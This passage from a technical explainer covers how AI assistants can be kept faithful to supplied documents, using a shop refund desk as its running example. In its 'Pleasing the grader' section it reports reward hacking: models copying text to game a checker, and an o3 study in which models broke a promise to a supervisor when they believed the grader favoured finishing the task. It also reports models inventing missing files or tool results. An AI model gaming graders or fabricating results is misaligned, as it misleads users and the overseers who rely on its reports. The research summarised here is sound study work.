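| Building management | 123 | 58% | 63% | 63% | 91% |
| Airline services | 210 | 58% | 67% | 64% | 93% |

These numbers are low for a collection of only 53 documents. Lin and colleagues suggest that similar procedures are easy to confuse, and that the right one often depends on a cause the operator hasn't mentioned. For example, an overheating system may need different procedures depending on why it overheated.

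SOPRAG first compares the question with each procedure's title and one-line summary. It then scores the best candidates using three maps that a language model made in advance. These cover the equipment each procedure mentions, the causes and symptoms it deals with, and the order of its steps. SOPRAG puts every step of the chosen procedure into the input, in order, so if the choice is correct, the middle steps should not be lost. In data centres, a version without the map of steps ranked the right procedure first only 28% of the time, no better than keyword search. The full system's advantage is less consistent elsewhere, and in airline services plain vector search ranked the right procedure first more often.

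Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the answers for "SOP quality" (SOP stands for standard operating procedure), that is, whether they were step-by-step, precise, concise and clear. On the data-centre questions, SOPRAG scored a perfect 1.00 for SOP quality, but it ranked the right procedure first only 40% of the time and scored 0.77 for faithfulness to the retrieved text. A clear numbered list can score well for SOP quality even when it comes from the wrong procedure, and nobody tested the answers by carrying out the steps.

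A skill avoids the cutting problem because the model opens its main instructions as one file, but the model may fail to open that file.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

A search almost always returns something. If the handbook has no rule on used kettles, the search might return passages on unopened kettles or used clothing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish passages that are merely on the subject from passages that are enough to answer from. They define context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

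The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a program can apply it to new questions in real time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the passages matched the labels on 81%, and that check is impossible for a new question because the answer isn't known yet.

Joren and colleagues used this classifier to sort questions from three public test sets. In one set, whose questions require several facts, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context even though the test's creators had supplied the passages. They then gave the questions to leading models of 2024, with and without the passages.

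The models abstained less often when given the passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that decline is desirable, since many passages did contain the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. They also found wrong answers when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not have prevented every error.

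The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time. For others, the passages supplied one fact and the model had learned the next in training. For instance, one set of passages listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to supply the role one of them had played on television.

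Because of these correct answers, Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the context is insufficient. They instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, and have the model abstain when the combined score falls below a threshold that the operator chooses. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, though it made no difference for one small model on one of the test sets. For the refund desk, abstaining whenever the context is insufficient is probably still better, because the shop can't vouch for a returns rule that the model guessed, even though a correct guess would count on a quiz.

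A sufficiency check would not have helped the customer with the clearance kettle. The 14-day rule alone gives a plausible answer to her question, so the check would count the context as sufficient even though the exception is missing.

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely which passages models use. It has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages from the web and private document collections, with human labels marking the relevant ones. The models tended to summarise too much of what they received. The best score for keeping an answer to the relevant passages was 60%. When no passage was relevant, even the best model declined to answer only 31% of the time. Models did worse on time-sensitive questions and on those that depended on sparse private documents, which is close to the refund desk's situation.

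Two of the three products in Do Rosario's test did far better, declining about 80% of the questions their documents didn't cover. The tests differ in too many ways to credit this to a year of progress. One likely reason is that an empty search result is a clearer signal to decline than a set of loosely related passages.

### The file that never arrives

Sometimes the model gets no document because an upload fails, a user forgets the attachment, or a program sends a template without filling in the document's slot. The model should then ask for the file.

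Developers describe tests of this in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation, and 500 that ask the model to use a tool it doesn't have, for instance to query a database. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model avoided making something up.

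| Model | Missing attachment or other reference | Unavailable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |

Mythos 5 invented the missing material in 18% of cases, twice as often as Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the version on general release, has the same weights. Anthropic links the result to Mythos 5's greater readiness to attempt an answer, which also helped it get more knowledge questions right. Anthropic built the tool set from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had made something up, so those rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often this happens in ordinary use. At the refund desk, an invented tool result could do more damage than an invented document. If the connection to the order database dropped, the assistant might report a purchase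 date it never looked up.

The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 seems to do this less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, from September, describes about 4,100 simulated sessions in which other models probed it. Mythos 5.1 invented or misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than its predecessors. Anthropic considers these scores useful mainly for comparing models. Neither that card's honesty section nor the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes a missing-attachment test, so it is unclear how the newer models would do on the June prompts.

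Users can make a missing file easier to notice. OpenAI suggests telling the model to give the section number, section title and exact text behind each answer, and to reply "No information found" when the document has no answer. A model without the file could still invent those details, but the user could check them against the document.

### Searching or inserting the whole document

Putting the entire document into the input removes the need to cut it into pieces, write a search phrase and rank the results. Extraction errors and reading mistakes can still occur. In the clearance example, the search-based system was right 77% of the time, so a model with the whole handbook in its context has to be right more often than that to be the better choice. Whether it is depends mostly on how much accuracy it loses as the input gets longer, which varies between models.

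Some questions need the whole document. If a user asks for every exception to the 14-day rule, a search that returns five passages may miss an exception that appears elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that its mixture of pasted text and search can work poorly for summarising very large documents or comparing several, and suggests working with one document at a time.

Retrieving more text doesn't necessarily bring the same benefit. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on source text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, somewhat more questions had sufficient context. Raising it again to 10,000 made almost no further difference, perhaps because the short lists of passages had run out.

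The five-step refund procedure is a few lines long, so it should never depend on a search. The 60-page handbook is roughly 40,000 tokens and fits easily in a current model's context, though processing it for every question costs more than processing a few passages. A retailer with thousands of product manuals has to search, but it can use the search just to choose a manual and then insert the whole manual, much as SOPRAG does with procedures.

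## Prompts, decoding and fine-tuning that favour the supplied text

The assistant can still wrongly tell a customer that she has 30 days, even with the whole refund procedure in its context. To prevent this, a builder can add an instruction, change how the software picks each token, or train the model further. An instruction takes a minute to write and works with any model. Changing how tokens are picked requires access to the model's scores, and training requires examples and a model whose weights the builder can change.

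### Instructions

The usual instruction is some version of "answer only from the document, and say so if the answer isn't there". Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested how such an instruction affects four inexpensive commercial models. They planted made-up facts about fictional characters in Balzac's novels, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They then asked about facts the text stated, conclusions a reader could draw from it, and things it didn't contain. In the ordinary prompt, they asked for the most logical answer that followed from the text. In the strict prompt, they added a set reply to give when the information was missing and the words "Don't make it up."

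| Model | Stated facts found, ordinary prompt | Stated facts found, strict prompt | Avoided inventing, ordinary prompt | Avoided inventing, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The strict prompt made almost no difference to Gemini and Claude, and helped DeepSeek with little downside. ChatGPT-5-mini invented much less, but it also started refusing questions whose answers were in the text. When its context was full, it found 72% of the stated facts under the strict prompt and 89% under the ordinary one.

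Those refusals can be mistaken for faithfulness, an effect that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call "faithfulness masking". A model that declined every question would get a perfect score for not inventing anything. Suppose the refund desk gets 1,000 questions and its procedure covers 900 of them. At ChatGPT-5-mini's average rates, the strict prompt would cut invented answers from about 26 to 10 and raise missed answers from about 32 to 87. A shop might accept that, since passing 55 more customers to staff could cost less than misinforming 16. But a builder who tests the assistant only on questions the procedure doesn't cover won't detect the increase in missed answers.

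An instruction also has much less influence than the document it refers to. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) ran six open models on the same questions and changed one part of the prompt at a time. In one version they reversed the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage, and in another they kept the instruction but replaced the passage with an unrelated one. Replacing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did (median across models). A stricter instruction, to follow the passage even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge, raised scores on two sets of altered passages by 3.4 and 1.2 points.

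Those gains look small compared with Jeripity Venkata's results, where an instruction to use only the document worked in almost every case. Lee's models were much smaller, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the passages were longer than one sentence. An instruction probably helps a leading commercial model more than a small open one. It may also work better for resolving conflicts than for preventing guesses, since Google's product kept guessing in Do Rosario's test despite an instruction to decline.

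### Context-aware decoding

A model's token probabilities come from raw scores, and decoding is the process of turning those scores into a choice of token. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without it. It then scores each token $y$ as

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+a)\,s_{\text{with}}(y) - a\,s_{\text{without}}(y).$$

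The number $a$ sets the strength of the correction, and $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the assistant is choosing between two answers about the returns period, and treat each answer as a single token. With $a=1$, the scores might be:

| Answer | With the document | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| "30 days" | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.5 = 1.9 |

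If these were the only options, ordinary decoding would pick 30 days about 55% of the time. The document raises the score of "14 days" by 1.5 and lowers that of "30 days" by 0.3. The formula amplifies both changes, so the assistant now says 14 days about 83% of the time. In this example, the shop's rule of 14 days scores higher than 30 days for any $a$ above roughly 0.11.

Shi and colleagues used $a=0.5$ for summaries and $a=1$ for passages that contradicted the model's training. The largest LLaMA model they tested gave the altered passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding. The correction raised this to 37.7%, but the model still got most of the questions wrong.

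More recent models already follow documents better, which leaves less to gain. When Lee and colleagues applied the same method to their six models, the average score on altered passages rose from 60.3 to 68.1. On ordinary passages, where the document agreed with what the model had learned, the average fell from 74.7 to 72.6.

The loss follows from the formula. If a shop's rule really is 30 days, the answer "30 days" might score 4.0 with the document and, because the figure is so common, 2.5 without it, for a total of 5.5. A reply such as "not stated" makes little sense when there is no document, so it might score 2.5 with one and −1.5 without, for a total of 6.5. The correction therefore replaces the right answer with a false "not stated". Lee and colleagues found real cases of this. In one, a model with the correction was asked when the US hockey team won the Olympics and replied "not provided",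 although the passage gave the years 1960 and 1980.

Their own method makes two separate comparisons:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ell(y) + \gamma_D\big(\ell(y)-\ell_D(y)\big) + \gamma_E\big(\ell(y)-\ell_E(y)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, $\ell_D$ its log-probability with the instruction reversed, and $\ell_E$ its log-probability with an unrelated passage. Reversing the instruction matters mostly when the passage contradicts the model's memory, so Lee and colleagues could give that comparison the larger weight ($\gamma_D=1$, $\gamma_E=0.5$) with little harm on other passages. Scores rose by 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, this method turned 3.7% of the models' originally correct answers wrong, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding.

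The improvement requires running the model three times, which roughly triples the processing and time. It helps little when the passage doesn't contain the answer. In those cases, when the prompt asked the model to reply "unknown", the share of such replies rose from 44% to 50%.

### Boosting words from the document

Context-fidelity boosting, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in April 2026, adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source text. The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. A second version increases the bonus when the document changes the model's predictions more, and a third gives a larger share of it to the tokens that seem most relevant at that point in the answer.

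With a bonus of 1, "14 days" in the earlier example would score 3.0 and beat "30 days" at 2.2. But the bonus doesn't lower the score of the remembered answer, so "30 days" would still have won if the model had scored it 3.5. A fixed bonus also doesn't help the model choose between two words that both occur in the source. The refund procedure contains "refuse" and "approve", so both get the same bonus whatever the customer's purchase date.

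The results fit this account. The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B, using the best version of boosting in each row. The factual consistency score comes from an automatic checker.

| Task | Context-aware decoding | Adaptive version of it | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries, factual consistency | 45.8 | 42.8 | 66.9 |
| Questions where document and memory agree, accuracy | 66.8% | 48.4% | 73.4% |
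| Questions where they conflict, accuracy | 58.5% | 86.5% | 34.9% |

The adaptive version, AdaCAD, adjusts the strength of the correction according to how far the document shifts the predictions. Its large lead on conflicts may not carry over to other set-ups, because Lee and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than plain context-aware decoding on the same kind of altered passages.

Three annotators also rated 200 outputs for faithfulness on a five-point scale. Boosting averaged 4.31, against 3.82 for context-aware decoding and 4.03 for the adaptive version. Half of those outputs came from the conflict questions, where boosting had by far the lowest accuracy, so the ratings are hard to reconcile with the automatic scores. The main comparisons also leave out ordinary decoding, so it is unclear how much boosting improves on it.

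Builders can try any of these methods on an open model they run, but not on a custom GPT, because the product doesn't expose the scores.

### Fine-tuning a model on facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that training the shop's rules into the model so that it no longer needs the document can damage what it has already learned. In their study, a hallucination is a wrong answer given from memory, without a document.

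Researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt. If the model never produced the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping the training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked largely avoided the harm, because by then the model had picked up few of the new facts. Training until it had learned everything made it worse. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the test accuracy, in per cent, with a straight-line formula:

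$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning a set made up only of known facts gives a prediction of 44.2%, and learning one made up only of unknown facts gives 28.6%. The damage reached even well-established facts. After full training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions in the best-known category. It had answered 95.6% of them at the early stopping point.

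In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer open models. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when they trained on known facts only.

They traced the damage to interference between similar facts. Teaching a model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece led it to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the city names with random codes caused almost no damage, even with a million new facts. A shop's returns policy closely resembles those of thousands of other shops, so training a model on it risks the same interference.

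Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they briefly trained the model on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for drifting from the copy's predictions as it learned new facts. This cut the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. In the second, they trained only the attention weights. The model learned the question-and-answer format and kept its old knowledge, but got only 1% of the new facts right. This could be useful to a builder who wants to change a model's behaviour without teaching it facts.

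Simpler remedies seem to help less. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old facts back into training only partly prevented the damage. Timing may matter, since *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced the errors.

Another approach removes unfamiliar facts from the training examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested each claim in 3,468 example answers by questioning the model about it before training, and deleted the claims it couldn't recall consistently. They then trained a small Qwen model on what was left and had it write biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% for a model trained on the original answers. It also refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4. Supported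 claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and a rough calculation from these figures suggests that false claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. The model trained on the edited answers was more cautious, and Becker and colleagues warn against taking the result to mean that it knew more.

They call fine-tuning a poor way to add knowledge and recommend retrieval or further pretraining. Keeping the 14-day rule in the supplied text is also more practical for the refund desk. When head office changes the rule, someone can edit a line of text in a minute, whereas a figure in the weights stays there until the next round of training.

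### Fine-tuning a model to use documents

Training can instead teach a model how to use whatever document it receives. One way is to train it on documents that contradict what it has learned, so that it can answer correctly only by reading them. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents 99,094 such examples, built from two existing sets of questions. A program replaces the name, date or number that answers each question with another of the same type throughout the passage. For example, an altered passage about the apparition at Lourdes says that the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori.

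Ju and colleagues list no trained model among their contributions, so the data has no measured gain over a baseline yet. The data is also worth inspecting before use, because automatic replacement produces oddities such as "Amritsar, Illinois". In one example they print, the new answer is Sri Lanka but the altered passage still reads "Maldives". That may be a misprint, but training on an example like it would teach the model to ignore its document. They found no leftover names in a check of 200 examples, but those all came from the half of the data that doesn't include the Sri Lanka example.

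Training on altered facts teaches a model what to do when its document and memory disagree, but not what to do when the document has no answer. Trust-Align, from DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, addresses this. Its 19,000 training examples each contain a question, some documents, a good response and a bad one. In one illustration, a user asks where Barack Obama was born, but the documents give only his date of birth. A model replies that he was born in Hawaii on 4 August 1961 and cites the first document, which supports the date but not the place. The right response is to say that the documents don't contain the answer.

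DeCLaRe Lab's score combines correct answers, good citations and appropriate refusals. It penalises both refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones, so a model can't raise its score by declining everything. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on part of the data raised its score by 6.2, 23.3 and 7.4 points on three test sets. Some improvement was likely, because the training examples demonstrate exactly the behaviour the score measures. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may have less to gain.

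In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) produced deliberately unfaithful answers by switching off 100 of the attention heads that copy information from documents. In a Llama 2 model, this cut the share of supported sentences from 80% to 36%. The resulting errors had about the same mix of inventions, incomplete answers and inconsistencies as the model's natural ones.

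They then trained the model on both kinds of answer, with one marker in front of faithful answers and another in front of unfaithful ones. To generate an answer, the software runs the trained model with each marker and subtracts part of the unfaithful version's scores from the faithful version's, much as context-aware decoding subtracts the scores without the document.

The method, RHIO, raised the share of supported sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model's long answers to 82.4%, from 73.0% with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. GPT-4o scored 82.3% on the same test. But on one of the five question sets, the answers covered 42% of the points in the reference answers, down from 48%, so part of the gain may come from writing less. The documents always contained enough to answer the question, so the test did not measure whether the model declines to answer when they don't.

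### Rewarding supported answers

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many answers, scores each one and makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score includes a check of whether the document supports the answer, the model gets direct feedback on grounding. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) used an earlier version of this idea with made-up short questions. A program could check the answers by simple rules, so the method needed no human labels.

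*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied rewards to the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. On a set of questions about news articles, a small DeepSeek model's answers kept to the article 67% of the time. Only 6% of its reasoning passages had no unsupported sentences, though 39% had none that affected the answer. Rewarding only correct answers would therefore often reinforce faulty reasoning.

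FaithRL uses a verifier to check each sentence of the model's reasoning. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the software cuts the reasoning there and has the model continue from the last supported sentence. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence also earns a reward of 1 and each unsupported one a penalty of 1. Across five question sets, the small model's faithfulness rose from 66.2% to 79.8% and its accuracy score from 44.9 to 62.3. The best competing methods reached 77.3% for faithfulness and 54.2 for accuracy. Much of the improvement in faithfulness therefore doesn't depend on rewarding individual sentences.

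Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, estimated the risk of an unsupported answer from activity in the model's attention heads. They trained a small program on pairs of true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then used its risk estimate as a penalty in a system whose separately trained parts plan the query, select the evidence and write the answer. On three base models, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 10.7, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points lower than with the strongest similar system. This is somewhat surprising, since the program learned to recognise truth and never saw examples of support. It might well fail to flag a true statement that isn't in the document, such as the refund assistant's remark about card payments.

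### Pleasing the grader

The main objection to all these rewards is that a model may learn to satisfy the scorer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that when the reward is the share of sentences a checker marks as supported, the easiest way to raise it is to copy sentences from the documents, because a copied sentence almost always passes. Models trained this way copied, and their rewards rose, but none of them beat the original model when two language models compared whole answers.

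The remedy was a reward that counts a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the documents support it, and it helps answer the question. This produced better answers than the other rewards, but the judges rated them only about equal to the untrained model's. Copying might be harmless at a refund desk, since the exact rule is a good answer for a customer who asks about the time limit. It is a bigger problem when an answer has to combine several passages.

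*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When the reward required both a correct answer and reasoning consistent with it, the models learned shortcuts, such as following helpful captions the researchers had added to the prompt. They didn't learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding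 task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the model had followed the leadership's wishes, the difference would have been reversed. On some other tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over the training run, though not equally.

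A high verifier score is therefore weak evidence that a model trained to be grounded aims to follow the document. A model that aims to satisfy the verifier gives the same answers as long as the verifier is right. The answers differ where the verifier makes mistakes, or where the model has reason to think that nothing is checking. Højmark and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can produce a tendency to aim for the verifier's approval, but not how strong that tendency is in a refund assistant. They didn't test document-based answers, and versions of o3 without safety training may behave differently from the models that people use.

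The gains from faithfulness rewards don't seem to come only from models learning to satisfy the grader. Nie's models also gave more correct answers, which a model can't achieve just by fooling a verifier. Jia based the penalty on attention activity and used a separate test of the finished answers to measure the reported drop in unsupported claims. A builder can take the same precaution by testing the trained model with a verifier not used in training and having people read some of the answers.

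### Which technique suits which failure

| Failure at the refund desk | First thing to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure says 14 days and the assistant says 30 | An instruction to follow the procedure; on an open model, decoding that contrasts answers with and without it | Decoding can spoil answers that were already right |
| The procedure doesn't cover used kettles and the assistant invents a rule | An instruction to abstain, then training on answerable and unanswerable questions | The assistant may refuse questions that the procedure answers |
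| A long reply adds details from other shops | Training that contrasts faithful and unfaithful answers, or rewards supported sentences | Shorter answers, copying |
| The assistant gives last year's rule | Replace the text in its instructions | Fine-tuning the new rule into the weights could damage other knowledge |
| The assistant refuses a refund without looking up the date | Training on complete examples of the procedure in use | The model can still find a shortcut |

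The last failure differs from the others because the assistant's reply may be fully supported. Fine-tuning on the text of the procedure won't fix it, because that trains the assistant to recite steps such as "Look up the purchase date". To carry out that step, the assistant has to output a query to the order database and then make a decision based on the result.

Useful training examples would therefore include the customer's message, the query, the date it returned and the decision. They should also include cases where the same message leads to different decisions, so that the model can't get the right answer from the wording alone. For example, "about a month ago" should lead to different decisions for a toaster bought 33 days ago and one bought 12 days ago.

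Rewarding correct decisions isn't enough either. If 95 of every 100 customers who say "about a month ago" are past the limit, an assistant that refuses them all without checking earns 95% of the available reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of models that reach correct answers to science questions by shortcuts, conjectures that this kind of reward may be why they do it. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model worked out the solution or found it by a lucky search. The study recommends penalising bad process during training.

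Rewarding the query also leaves a loophole, because a model could make the query and ignore the date. To avoid relying on training for this step, the shop's software can block any decision until the date comes back and then compare the date with the limit.

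## How a program checks each claim against the document

A busy shop's refund assistant sends too many replies for staff to check by hand, so the shop needs a verifier, a program that checks them. Most verifiers split the answer into single claims, find the passage relevant to each one, decide whether the passage supports the claim, and combine the decisions.

### A five-claim answer

A customer asks how refunds work, and the assistant replies: "Hi! You have 14 days from purchase to ask for a refund. I'll need your order number. I can approve up to £50, and a manager handles anything larger. The money will reach your account within five days."

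*ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) sets out the routine as a recipe. The program splits the answer and drops text such as "Hi!", which contains no fact to check. It also cuts the document into passages and picks out the most relevant ones for each claim. A model then estimates how likely it is that the passage implies the claim. For this reply, the result should be:

| Claim | Matching text in the procedure | Label |
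|---|---|---|
| Customers have 14 days from purchase to ask for a refund | Step 3 | Supported |
| The assistant needs the order number | Step 1 | Supported |
| The assistant can approve refunds of up to £50 | Step 5 | Supported |
| A manager handles refunds over £50 | Step 5 | Supported |
| The money arrives within five days | None | Not mentioned |

The usual support score is

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

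If the assistant had also given the time limit as 30 days, that claim would be labeled "contradicted" and the score would fall to 0.6. The score treats the two errors alike, although a wrong time limit could make a customer miss her refund. Padding the original reply with five more supported claims would raise its score to 0.9, but it would still contain the invented payment time. Many verifiers therefore fail the whole answer if any claim is unsupported.

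Under that rule, long answers fail much more often than short ones. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the share of 20-claim answers with at least one unsupported claim is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

If 98% of claims are supported and errors occur independently, about 10% of five-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. The share is lower if errors cluster in a few answers. A figure such as "98% supported" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to claims, sentences or whole answers.

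The verifier can only check a claim against the text it receives. If the search missed the exception for clearance items and the verifier is given the same passages, it will wrongly pass the claim that a clearance kettle has a 14-day limit. The verifier also can't use the procedure to confirm "I have checked your purchase date", because only the trace shows what the assistant did.

### How finely to split

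A verifier that treats "I can approve up to £50, and the money will reach your account within five days" as one claim may find only the £50 in the procedure and still pass both halves. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this error recurs with multi-part statements.

Splitting a claim too finely can produce one the assistant never made, as when a program shortens "a manager handles anything larger" to "a manager handles refunds". In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a program that forced every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) was up to 27.6 points less accurate than asking a model about the whole claim. Splitting each claim into only as many facts as it contained reduced the worst loss to 7.4 points.

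Splitting a claim well doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found large gains when each part came with its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but smaller gains or even losses when the evidence related only to the claim as a whole.

The best size also depends on the verifier. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues compared checking summaries claim by claim with checking them whole on four test sets. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries a verifier catches and the share of good ones it passes, so random guessing scores 50%. Splitting summaries into claims helped four of the five smallest classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better with whole summaries, averaging 77.4% compared with 73.0% for split claims, though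 the prompts also differed.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *FaithBench*, using the same model on a harder set of summaries. Tools that split the text before giving it to GPT-4o did 6 to 10 points better than GPT-4o reading the whole summary. The published results don't settle which method is better, so a builder would have to try both. Splitting does at least show which claim failed, which an auditor needs to know.

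### Four kinds of verifier

Small trained classifiers are the cheapest checkers to run. HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), from the company Vectara, takes a document and an answer and returns a single score with no explanation. Vectara recommends counting any score below 0.5 as a failure. The open version has only 110 million weights.

A prompted model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare an answer with a document. It returns a verdict and can also give its reasons. Research from 2024 found such judges weaker than trained classifiers, but *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that they now often rival detectors trained on labelled examples. On realistic answers, every detector in that study still fell well short of what a user would want.

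FaithJudge (Tamber and colleagues) also shows the judge other answers based on the same document, in which people have marked the errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a model judge several times in a fixed sequence.

| Verifier | Input | Output | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Document and answer | One score | 65.8% balanced accuracy over four test sets; 52.6% on FaithBench |
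| o3-mini, prompted | Document, answer and instructions | A verdict | 75.0% over the four sets; 68.8% on FaithBench |
| FaithJudge, using o3-mini | The same, plus other answers with marked errors | A verdict | 84.0% on FaithBench |
| RT4CHART, using GPT-4o mini | Question, retrieved passages and answer | A label for each claim, its place in the answer and the evidence | Catches 71.8% of bad answers; 84.5% of its flags are right |

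FaithBench scores are low by design. FaithBench selected passages whose summaries popular detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed on, so it is especially hard for those detectors.

The marked examples made a large difference to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With them, it caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. However, FaithJudge requires answers from the same document that people have already marked. That is impractical for an assistant that searches thousands of files, but it could suit the refund desk, which has one short procedure and many replies based on it. In the FaithBench test, the judge had nine marked summaries per article, so a shop might not need many marked replies.

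RT4CHART splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with short, overlapping stretches of the source, and then checks it again against the whole source. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer about a software subscription says that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence in the source limits extensions to the free trial, another limits them to new users who verify their identity, and a third gives the length. No short stretch contains all three, so the first check labels the claim "not in context". The second check combines the sentences and changes the label to "entailed", meaning supported. After both checks, the program fails the answer if any claim is contradicted or lacks support.

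Yu and colleagues report their main result as an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real errors that the verifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A detector's F1 score is low if either its precision or its recall is low. Vectara's detector, for example, had a precision of 1.00 on one test set because it never flagged a good answer, but its recall was low because it caught only 26.9% of the bad ones. Its F1 was therefore 0.42, although the plain average of its precision and recall is 0.63.

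RT4CHART scored 0.776 on the same set, while a single prompt to GPT-4o mini, the model inside RT4CHART, scored 0.727. So most of RT4CHART's lead over Vectara's detector comes from using a language model as the judge, rather than from the extra stages. The stages help more with locating the error. F1 for marking the right stretch of the answer rose from 0.08 with the single prompt to 0.40 with RT4CHART, which still leaves many errors for a human reader to locate.

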